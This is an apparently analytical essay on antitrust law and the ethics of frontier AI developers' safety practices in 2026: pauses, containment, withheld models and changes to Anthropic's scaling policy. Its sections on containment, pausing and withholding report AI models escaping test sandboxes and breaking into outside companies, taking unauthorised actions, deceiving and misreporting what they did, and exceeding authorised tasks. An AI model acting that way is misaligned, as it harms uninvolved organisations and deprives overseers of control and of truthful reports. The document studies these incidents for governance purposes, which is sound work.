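An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks. But he points out that the features that make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments,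 inspections and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. The companies could face years of litigation and triple damages.

Each of the three firms can therefore install the safety measure without asking anyone. They could probably also develop a common technical standard for it, which a court would normally judge by the rule of reason. They couldn't safely agree to raise prices to recover the 8 million, or to produce less until all of them had installed the measure.

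Public statements can make it hard to tell whether firms acted alone or agreed with each other. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The complaint doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Courts have held that competitors who merely watch and imitate one another haven't made an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need to show more than similar announcements. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the parties were still disputing whether SpaceXAI could leave the case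 and go to arbitration.

Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did should be among the easiest statements to defend under antitrust law. A company that says it will slow down if its competitors do comes much closer to proposing a deal, and the FTC has in the past treated even an unaccepted invitation to collude as unfair competition.

### Whether developers need an exemption first

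Amodei wrote in his essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before acting on safety, the Los Angeles Times reports. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. He thought the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The lawsuit cites Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

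Most antitrust specialists seem closer to Altman on safety work in general. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all of a panel of experts opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts among officials. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has made the same objection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

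But firms can work together on safety in very different ways. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies may generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that this doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and limits the damages if the partners notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that such laws would only partly protect an agreement on pace.

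Altman therefore seems right about safeguards that a company adopts on its own and about exchanging technical warnings. Amodei has the better case if the companies want to bind one another to a common speed limit. Even then, a promise by federal officials not to sue wouldn't be enough, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Protection from those suits would have to come from Congress, which could also impose the limit itself. Meanwhile, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department and the FTC are also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

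EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A common safety standard could meet these conditions, but an agreement on a general slowdown would be much less likely to. Competition law can also protect a firm that wants to be stricter than its rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do it.

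## Required, permitted or beyond duty: the practices of frontier AI developers

The law leaves frontier developers free to be more careful than their rivals, and in 2026 several were. They tightened control over their tests, paused training, withheld a finished model and delayed starting a new one. Some of these steps may deserve praise, while others may be only what the companies owed the people they put at risk.

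A company's own description of a practice doesn't settle whether it is required, permitted or beyond duty. In his 1958 paper on supererogation, J. O. Urmson described a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. The doctor may feel that he has to go, but he couldn't tell other doctors that they have to go too. Companies can make the opposite mistake and present as a sacrifice something others could have demanded of them.

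### Whether entering the race was optional

Nobody has to build frontier AI. It doesn't follow that all of a developer's safety work is a bonus, even though the developer could have stayed out and done none. The philosopher Joe Horton discusses a puzzle in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) that helps to show why.

In Horton's case, a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child and lose her arms, or save both and lose her arms. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because she could save the other with no further sacrifice. But if saving one is wrong and saving neither isn't, a passer-by who won't save both apparently ought to save neither, which is absurd. Horton's solution is that a passer-by who is willing to lose her arms for one child has to save both, because she can't use the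 loss of her arms to justify leaving the other.

Anthropic's founders faced a similar choice. Amodei argues that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. Suppose he is right, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the company, 18% if it enters with ordinary safeguards, and 15% if it enters with better ones that require no extra sacrifice. Entering with ordinary safeguards is then like saving one child. It is better than staying out, but it is still wrong, and the company can't justify it by arguing that the risk would have been higher without the company.

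Most safeguards cost something, so Horton's argument covers only the cheapest. But unlike the passer-by, who endangers only herself, a developer endangers other people, so its duty is stricter. A developer is more like a driver, who doesn't have to drive but must pay for working brakes if she does. If entering with ordinary safeguards would raise the risk from 20% to 22%, it is not absurd to tell a company that won't pay for better ones to stay out.

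### Keeping models under test away from outsiders

Developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, often with the usual safeguards switched off, to learn what the models could do if misused. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from such a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, KTVU reports. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

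Better containment is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and says that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. But if a developer saves that money, organisations that took no part in the test bear the risk.

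Containment is therefore required, whatever rivals do. A break-in harms its victim just as much if other developers' models are breaking into other companies. Even Green, who thinks a common practice can sometimes justify joining in, would ask whether refraining would seriously harm the firm, and needing extra computing for part of its work is far from serious harm.

Testing is itself a safety measure, and very strict containment would make the tests less realistic, so there is good reason to allow some connections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet for one test, and Anthropic accepts that other tests may need it too. But the model took unauthorised actions during that test. A developer that allows a connection still has to check the barriers beforehand, tell the model what is off limits and be able to stop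 the test at once. Extra layers of isolation might be required for a strong model but beyond duty for a weak one.

A developer doesn't transfer its duty by hiring an outside evaluator. Anthropic chose to supply models with reduced safeguards, and it was in the best position to know what those models could do. It now asks every organisation that tests such models to follow a common set of precautions.

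### Pausing after an incident

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the July break-ins. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and didn't restart its largest run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the end of August. As the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out, neither company stopped altogether. Anthropic released a new model at about that time, though it had probably finished training the model earlier.

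A developer has to stop work that has just harmed outsiders until it has dealt with the cause, because it can no longer say that it didn't know about the danger. The time this takes will vary, so no fixed length of pause is right. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

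Suppose each week of training carries a 5% chance of another break-in that would cost outsiders 200 million, and pausing costs the developer 6 million a week. The expected harm is 10 million a week, so the developer should pause. Once repairs cut the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to 2 million a week, and the developer can reasonably start again.

An incident at one company also alerts its competitors to the risk. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Google disclosed that one of its models had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, KTVU reports. If Google knew about these break-ins at the time, disclosing them could have warned the other developers before July.

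Pausing work unrelated to an incident may go beyond duty. But OpenAI probably also had a duty to pause its largest run, even though that run hadn't caused the break-in. The company had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. A run that would produce a still stronger model needed better containment than OpenAI had in July.

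Each company lost less by pausing than it might seem, because its main competitor was pausing too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify and serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

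Later events support Adler. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, though this alert may not have had top priority. Still, the episode suggests that the August pause hadn't fixed everything. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools.

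### Withholding a finished model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. However, it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

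OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so withholding it cost only the extra revenue it would have earned over GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. Releasing the model would have put users at risk, along with anyone else whose systems it touched, and those other people would have had no chance to accept the risk. Users can accept a risk they know about, but a model that misreports its own actions keeps them from finding out what they have accepted.

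If the model was likely to damage outsiders' systems, OpenAI had a duty to withhold it. If it would mostly have annoyed its users, OpenAI was free to withhold it or sell it with a clear warning, and withholding it was an ordinary decision about quality. OpenAI would have gone beyond its duty only if the model was already safe enough to sell and the company gave up the revenue to make it safer still.

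Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is true, because it is hard to know what OpenAI's standard means. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits targets 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its simulations. Because the two tests rank the same models in opposite orders, outsiders learn little from Jain's statement that a third model "didn't quite meet the bar".

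Withholding a model could even do harm if customers switched to something worse. The relevant measure is then the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, including competitors' products. Suppose the new model exceeds its authority in 2% of tasks, the company's old model in 1% and a rival's in 3%. If the company withholds the new model and 20% of its customers leave for the rival, the average rate across all these customers will be 1.4%, compared with 2% if they all used the new model. Withholding it raises the average only if more than half the customers leave. If the rival's model exceeded its authority in 10% of tasks, the average would rise if more than about 11% left.

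Withholding a model also protects only against the risks of releasing it. OpenAI warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. If staff keep using a withheld model to write code and run experiments, some of the danger remains, and the company still gets part of the competitive benefit.

### Delaying training when nothing has gone wrong

Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph of Amodei's essay, in which he explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect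 its weights from theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and is moving technical staff to safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

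A six-week delay may be a larger sacrifice than it sounds. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier. But a commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. If Archimedes is right, the delay may still have been worthwhile, but it was a small sacrifice.

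Anthropic's motives may also have been mixed. Nolan reports that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Mixed motives matter only on definitions of supererogation that require an altruistic motive.

Without Anthropic's delay, people everywhere would have faced a greater risk from a stolen or badly aligned model. The delay could have been a duty rather than supererogatory even though there had been no accident and competitors hadn't done the same, because neither fact shows that the earlier safeguards were good enough. A driver who notices that her brakes are worn has to fix them before she drives, even if she has never crashed. If Anthropic believed that its security was inadequate for the next model, it had a duty to wait.

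A company can also hold itself to a higher standard than it owes others. A restaurant might close for a day to polish a kitchen that is already clean, but it would not wrong its customers by staying open. Anthropic's delay went beyond duty if its security was already adequate and it wanted a wider margin of safety. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how likely theft or serious misbehaviour was before the improvements.

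Anthropic's experience suggests that waiting for an incident is a poor policy, because a developer can already have good evidence that its training needs repairs. In April, Anthropic stopped changing the settings in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning and spent about a month checking them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the settings. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, and that the faults it missed may have contributed to the July incidents.

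There is also little reason to think the delay was wrong because it let less careful rivals catch up. Using the figures in Gan's race model, a six-week delay reduces a firm's chance of winning by only about two percentage points if it is level with its rivals. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount of time that autumn.

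### Stopping while others continue

A developer that stopped frontier development wouldn't have to close. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams, suggests that a lab could stop making its models more intelligent and instead work on products and on making models of the same capability more reliable. The sacrifice would still be enormous, because much of Anthropic's market value of more than $1 trillion presumably depends on future models.

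Anthropic's leaders argue that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would end up in front. The company used this argument when it gave up its earlier promise to pause (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

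The second and third reasons have nothing to do with competition and would count against a pause even if every developer in the world agreed to it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The first reason does concern competition, but it is more a reason to keep American developers ahead than to keep Anthropic ahead. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind the American frontier. Stopping alone would therefore help China much less than a pause by every American company would.

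Anthropic's best argument is that it is safer than its American rivals. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Suppose Anthropic also has a one in three chance of developing it first, and that stopping wouldn't change how dangerous its rivals are.

| Chance of catastrophe | Anthropic continues | Anthropic stops |
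|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's system | 6.7% | 0% |
| From a rival's system | 26.7% | 40% |
| Total | 33.3% | 40% |

On these figures, stopping makes the world more dangerous. Someone who cares only about total risk would therefore say that it would be wrong for Anthropic to stop.

Critics reply that a company may not expose people to grave danger just because somebody else would otherwise do so. In the table, Anthropic's own system has a 6.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and almost nobody at risk has agreed to this. In other industries, nobody would license a plant with that chance of killing millions of people on the ground that a competitor's would be worse.

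Saunders gives a less absolute version of this objection. One of his eight principles is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Because estimates can be wrong, he thinks benefits slightly greater than the harms aren't enough, and suggests that benefits ten times as great might be. In the table, Anthropic's participation prevents 13.3 percentage points of risk from rivals and causes 6.7, a ratio of two to one. If reducing the risk of catastrophe were the only benefit, Anthropic's system would have to be a tenth as dangerous as its rivals' to reach ten to one. Saunders also allows developers to count AI's benefits to science and the economy, but only if they estimate them as rigorously as the risks.

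The objection is weaker here than in the earlier example of the three plants. When one of those plants loses business to a more dangerous rival, the danger moves from one group of neighbours to another, whereas a global catastrophe would harm the same people whoever caused it. If the figures are right, each of those people is safer when Anthropic continues, and it is hard to see who could reasonably object. The objection would then rest mainly on the idea that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, which is a weak reason to prefer a higher chance of catastrophe for everybody.

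The figures may be wrong, and the company that relies on them has a great deal to gain. Any developer can believe that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build the technology safely, or why he expects the company would notice and stop if it couldn't. Saunders believes that some Western labs would be more responsible than others, but says the size of the difference is uncertain and may change. The summer's incidents don't suggest a large gap either. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong.

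Small changes to the figures can reverse the result. If Anthropic's system had a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, its participation would lower the total only from 40% to 38.3%. Its participation also makes the race faster. If its withdrawal slowed the race enough for its rivals to cut their risk from 40% to less than 33.3%, withdrawing would make everyone safer. In Gan's model, where every lab is equally dangerous, a lab that nearly stopped its capability research cut the risk from 75% to 57%.

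Much of a 2026 forum debate about whether Anthropic should pause alone concerned how a pause would affect others. Supporters proposed a three-month pause in which Anthropic would move all its resources to safety research, let outsiders verify the pause and ask its rivals to join. They argued that competitors were unlikely to gain much in three months, and that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had suggested they would stop if others did. They also pointed out that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute.

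Opponents answered that Anthropic had been able to name a specific danger from Mythos and give defenders time to fix it. A pause over a less definite danger, followed by a restart without much progress, might persuade nobody. They also thought a company could make such a gesture only once, so it should wait until more researchers at other labs shared its concerns. In the meantime it could use its market position to influence governments and recruit good people. This argument about timing is serious, but a company can repeat it every year while its rivals' systems become more capable.

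One supporter argued that it doesn't matter which developer leads. If alignment is easy enough for an advanced AI to solve, any leader will use its AI to solve it, since none wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is very hard, every leader will fail. But this leaves out the cases in between, where a careful developer would succeed and a hasty one would fail. Anthropic's argument depends on how likely those cases are and on whether Anthropic would be the careful developer.

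**Conditions for continuing.** Saunders's other principles help to distinguish developers with a good reason to race from those with only an excuse. He defines racing as doing something that would be bad for others because it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. Under his principles, a developer that races should write down when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals are and ask how bad it would be if they won. It should seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation, and seek the broadest legitimate authority for its decisions, including from people with no money or power at stake. It shouldn't give power to anyone unaccountable. Employees who see that their company can't keep such principles should, by default, leave.

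Saunders takes the idea of an exit partly from the Manhattan Project. When it became clear that Germany wouldn't get an atomic bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned because the reason for racing had gone, but most of his colleagues stayed.

Anthropic meets several of these conditions better than it did a year ago. It has asked for common limits and a law, admitted outside evaluators and published an estimate of the gap between the leading companies. But saying "we would stop" isn't an exit plan unless the company also says what evidence would lead it to stop. It also hasn't shown, with evidence that independent reviewers accept, that its participation prevents much more risk than it causes. The burden of proof should be on the company, because it creates the danger and profits from it. Until it meets that burden, its claim to be the safer developer is a possible reason to continue,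 but doesn't establish that it has a right to do so.

### Which verdicts depend on disputed facts

The philosophical views considered so far differ on how much a firm's duties depend on its rivals' conduct and on total risk. The table applies three of these views to the five practices.

| Practice | Firms must not endanger outsiders, whatever rivals do | Rivals' conduct can release a firm | Only the total risk matters |
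|---|---|---|---|
| Containing models under test | Required | Required | Required |
| Pausing the work behind an incident until repairs are complete | Required | Required | Required |
| Withholding a model that exceeds its authority | Required if it could seriously harm outsiders | The same, because the firm can bear the loss | Depends on where customers go |
| Delaying training by six weeks | Required if existing safeguards were inadequate | The same, because six weeks won't ruin the firm | Depends on what the delay improves and who takes the lead |
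| Stopping alone | Required if the firm's systems pose a grave risk | Not required if stopping would bring worse harm on others | Depends on how dangerous the rivals are and how much the race slows |

On the view that only total risk matters, even the second verdict could in theory change if a pause gave the lead to a far more dangerous rival. A pause of a few weeks in the summer of 2026, when the two main competitors were both pausing, was far from enough to do that.

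The larger a developer's lead, the longer it can hold back without losing its place, but it will eventually lose any lead if it stops permanently. Saunders points out that a competitor that has kept up by copying the leader may be unable to overtake it, so the leader might be able to slow down for longer than the gap suggests.

People who argue about the probability of catastrophe often need different figures. Someone who thinks that only total risk matters needs to know how much the risk differs between developers. If Anthropic's system and its rivals' were equally likely to cause a disaster, Anthropic couldn't justify continuing by claiming to be safer, whether that probability was 5% or 50%. Someone who thinks that no firm may impose a grave risk needs to know how dangerous the firm's own system is, and would find 50% intolerable even if every rival's system were more dangerous. Evaluators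 inside a single company can help to estimate how dangerous its systems are. To estimate the difference between companies, they would need comparable access to several of them, which they didn't have under the arrangements of autumn 2026.

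## How to write the commitment, and when it may be withdrawn

If a firm announces that it will meet a stricter safety standard, other people may rely on the announcement, and its wording determines what they can expect. The firm can promise to meet the standard whatever its rivals do, promise to meet it if they meet it too, or publish an intention that it remains free to revise.

### What each form does

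An unconditional promise helps outsiders most. If one of the three firms promises to adopt the safety measure, its neighbours can expect 15 million less harm a year and can hold the firm to its word in a bad year. But the promise gives rivals little reason to follow. In the version of the example where the firms share the cost of accidents, a rival is still 3 million better off not adopting the measure.

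A conditional promise can change that. Suppose firm A promises to adopt the stricter standards if both B and C do, and B and C believe the promise. The table shows B's annual gain or loss in millions.

| | C does not adopt | C adopts |
|---|---|---|
| B adopts | −3 | +7 |
| B does not adopt | 0 | +5 |

Without A's promise, B would gain only 2 million by adopting alongside C, so it would hold out. With the promise, B's adoption also brings in A, and B does better by adopting if it thinks C is more than 60% likely to adopt. The promise turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It must be binding, however, because once B and C have adopted, A would gain 10 million by breaking it and only 7 million by keeping it.

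A's offer works only because accidents at A's plant cost B money. If outsiders such as the plant's neighbours bear the whole cost, B and C gain nothing from A's adoption, so the offer gives them no reason to adopt. A can still say it has made a commitment, but the neighbours get no protection.

A firm that publishes an intention shows outsiders what it thinks is right and lets them measure how far it falls short. It can also aim at something it might not achieve, whereas a careful firm will promise only what it is sure it can do. But rivals can't count on an intention, and a firm under pressure can easily abandon it. A firm that would save 14 million a year by dropping the measure will keep to its intention only if it cares enough about outsiders or expects the embarrassment to cost it more.

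### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has used all three forms. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models and were modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

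That promise didn't depend on rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own models added. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic expected to loosen the promise substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's work on the subject, the company described itself as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

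The promise became conditional in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it also contained a broader exception for competition. The exception is in a footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the total risk from AI and urge the US government to regulate it.

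Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for everyone. The table summarises two of the four thresholds.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend its existing protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest threats | Make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to succeed |
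| Automating the work of top research teams | Research better security, log all critical development work and publish reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". It promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

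Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines roughly as one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It will also make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay development to do this.

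Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when outsiders most need protection. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did less, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that the company will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause when it hasn't promised to. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promise doesn't cover. The training delay it announced in November seems to be one of these cases, since Amodei claims only a narrow lead for any US developer. So a company may do more than it promises, but nobody could have relied on the delay beforehand.

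### Whether the reasons support the change

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem described earlier, in which a developer that pauses alone leaves less careful ones in the lead. Anthropic adds that careful developers would then lose the ability to do safety research, but admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also blames an anti-regulatory political climate and tests that couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any one company to put in place alone.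 The research institute RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

These reasons support different changes. Unclear tests are a reason to reword the thresholds or to act before it is certain that a model has crossed them, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. The lack of perfect security could make a pause burdensome by extending it for years, but not impossible, because a company can always decline to train a model. Only the collective action problem directly supports dropping the promise to pause, and that argument depends on whether Anthropic's rivals are more dangerous.

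Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. That is a real danger when a company judges itself, but the new policy doesn't remove it. Anthropic still decides whether its own model is "highly capable", and that decision can lead to a delay or an outside review.

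Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, worry that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have drawn public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that if Anthropic thinks only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

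On balance they still prefer the new policy to the two alternatives they consider. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to describe any added risk as small. But it could also have promised to pause for up to three months whenever safeguards were late. That would have preserved much of the warning without requiring the company to leave the race. With the figures in Gan's race model, if a lab starts level with two rivals, a three-month delay reduces its chance of winning from 33% to about 28%.

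### Clauses that let a developer match a careless rival

Anthropic's footnote wasn't unusual. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the wording at that time.

| Company | What could justify weaker safeguards or a lower risk rating | Conditions in the clause |
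|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk and urge US regulation |
| OpenAI | A rival has a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk overall, announce the change and stay stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Public models have similar abilities and weaker security | None |
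| Meta | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's particular model | None |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including downloadable models, already give similar help | None |
| Amazon | Existing tools, possibly including other models, already give similar help | None |

OpenAI's clause at least required an announcement. Meta built the comparison into the threshold. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could say that the catastrophe didn't depend on its own model, and neither would have anything to announce.

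Anthropic has since replaced its footnote with a procedure. Under version 3.0 of its policy, if Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also advises on changes to the policy, must both approve. This procedure is stricter than the footnote, but it sets no upper limit on the risk.

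Marginal risk is often a sensible measure. A model that repeats what is in every chemistry textbook adds little danger. But Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also explain why total risk may rise when a second developer lowers its safeguards to match the first:

- **Misuse.** A criminal may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may do more harm with both models than with either alone.
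- **Accidents.** If a model gives dangerous medical advice, more people will receive such advice when a second company allows it too.
- **Loss of control.** If one careless developer has a 1% chance of losing control of a model, two have almost a 2% chance between them, and ten have nearly 10%.

Standards can fall step by step when developers commit only to being stricter than their rivals. Suppose two developers take turns to review their safeguards, and each sets its own 5% above what it believes the other's to be. If each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10%, every review sets them 5.5% below the other's actual level. After ten reviews, safeguards have fallen by 43%, even though both developers tried to stay stricter each time. Underestimates are likely, because companies keep some safeguards secret and may be biased in favour of their own.

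Standards can fall even if every estimate is accurate. If five developers may each raise total risk by 5% a year, the risk can more than double in three years. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Measuring every change from a fixed date would prevent it, because the total increase would be visible. Anthropic now does something like this for the most dangerous biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, it suggests comparing what a team could do with its models to what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so that a rival's new release doesn't make Anthropic's model look safer.

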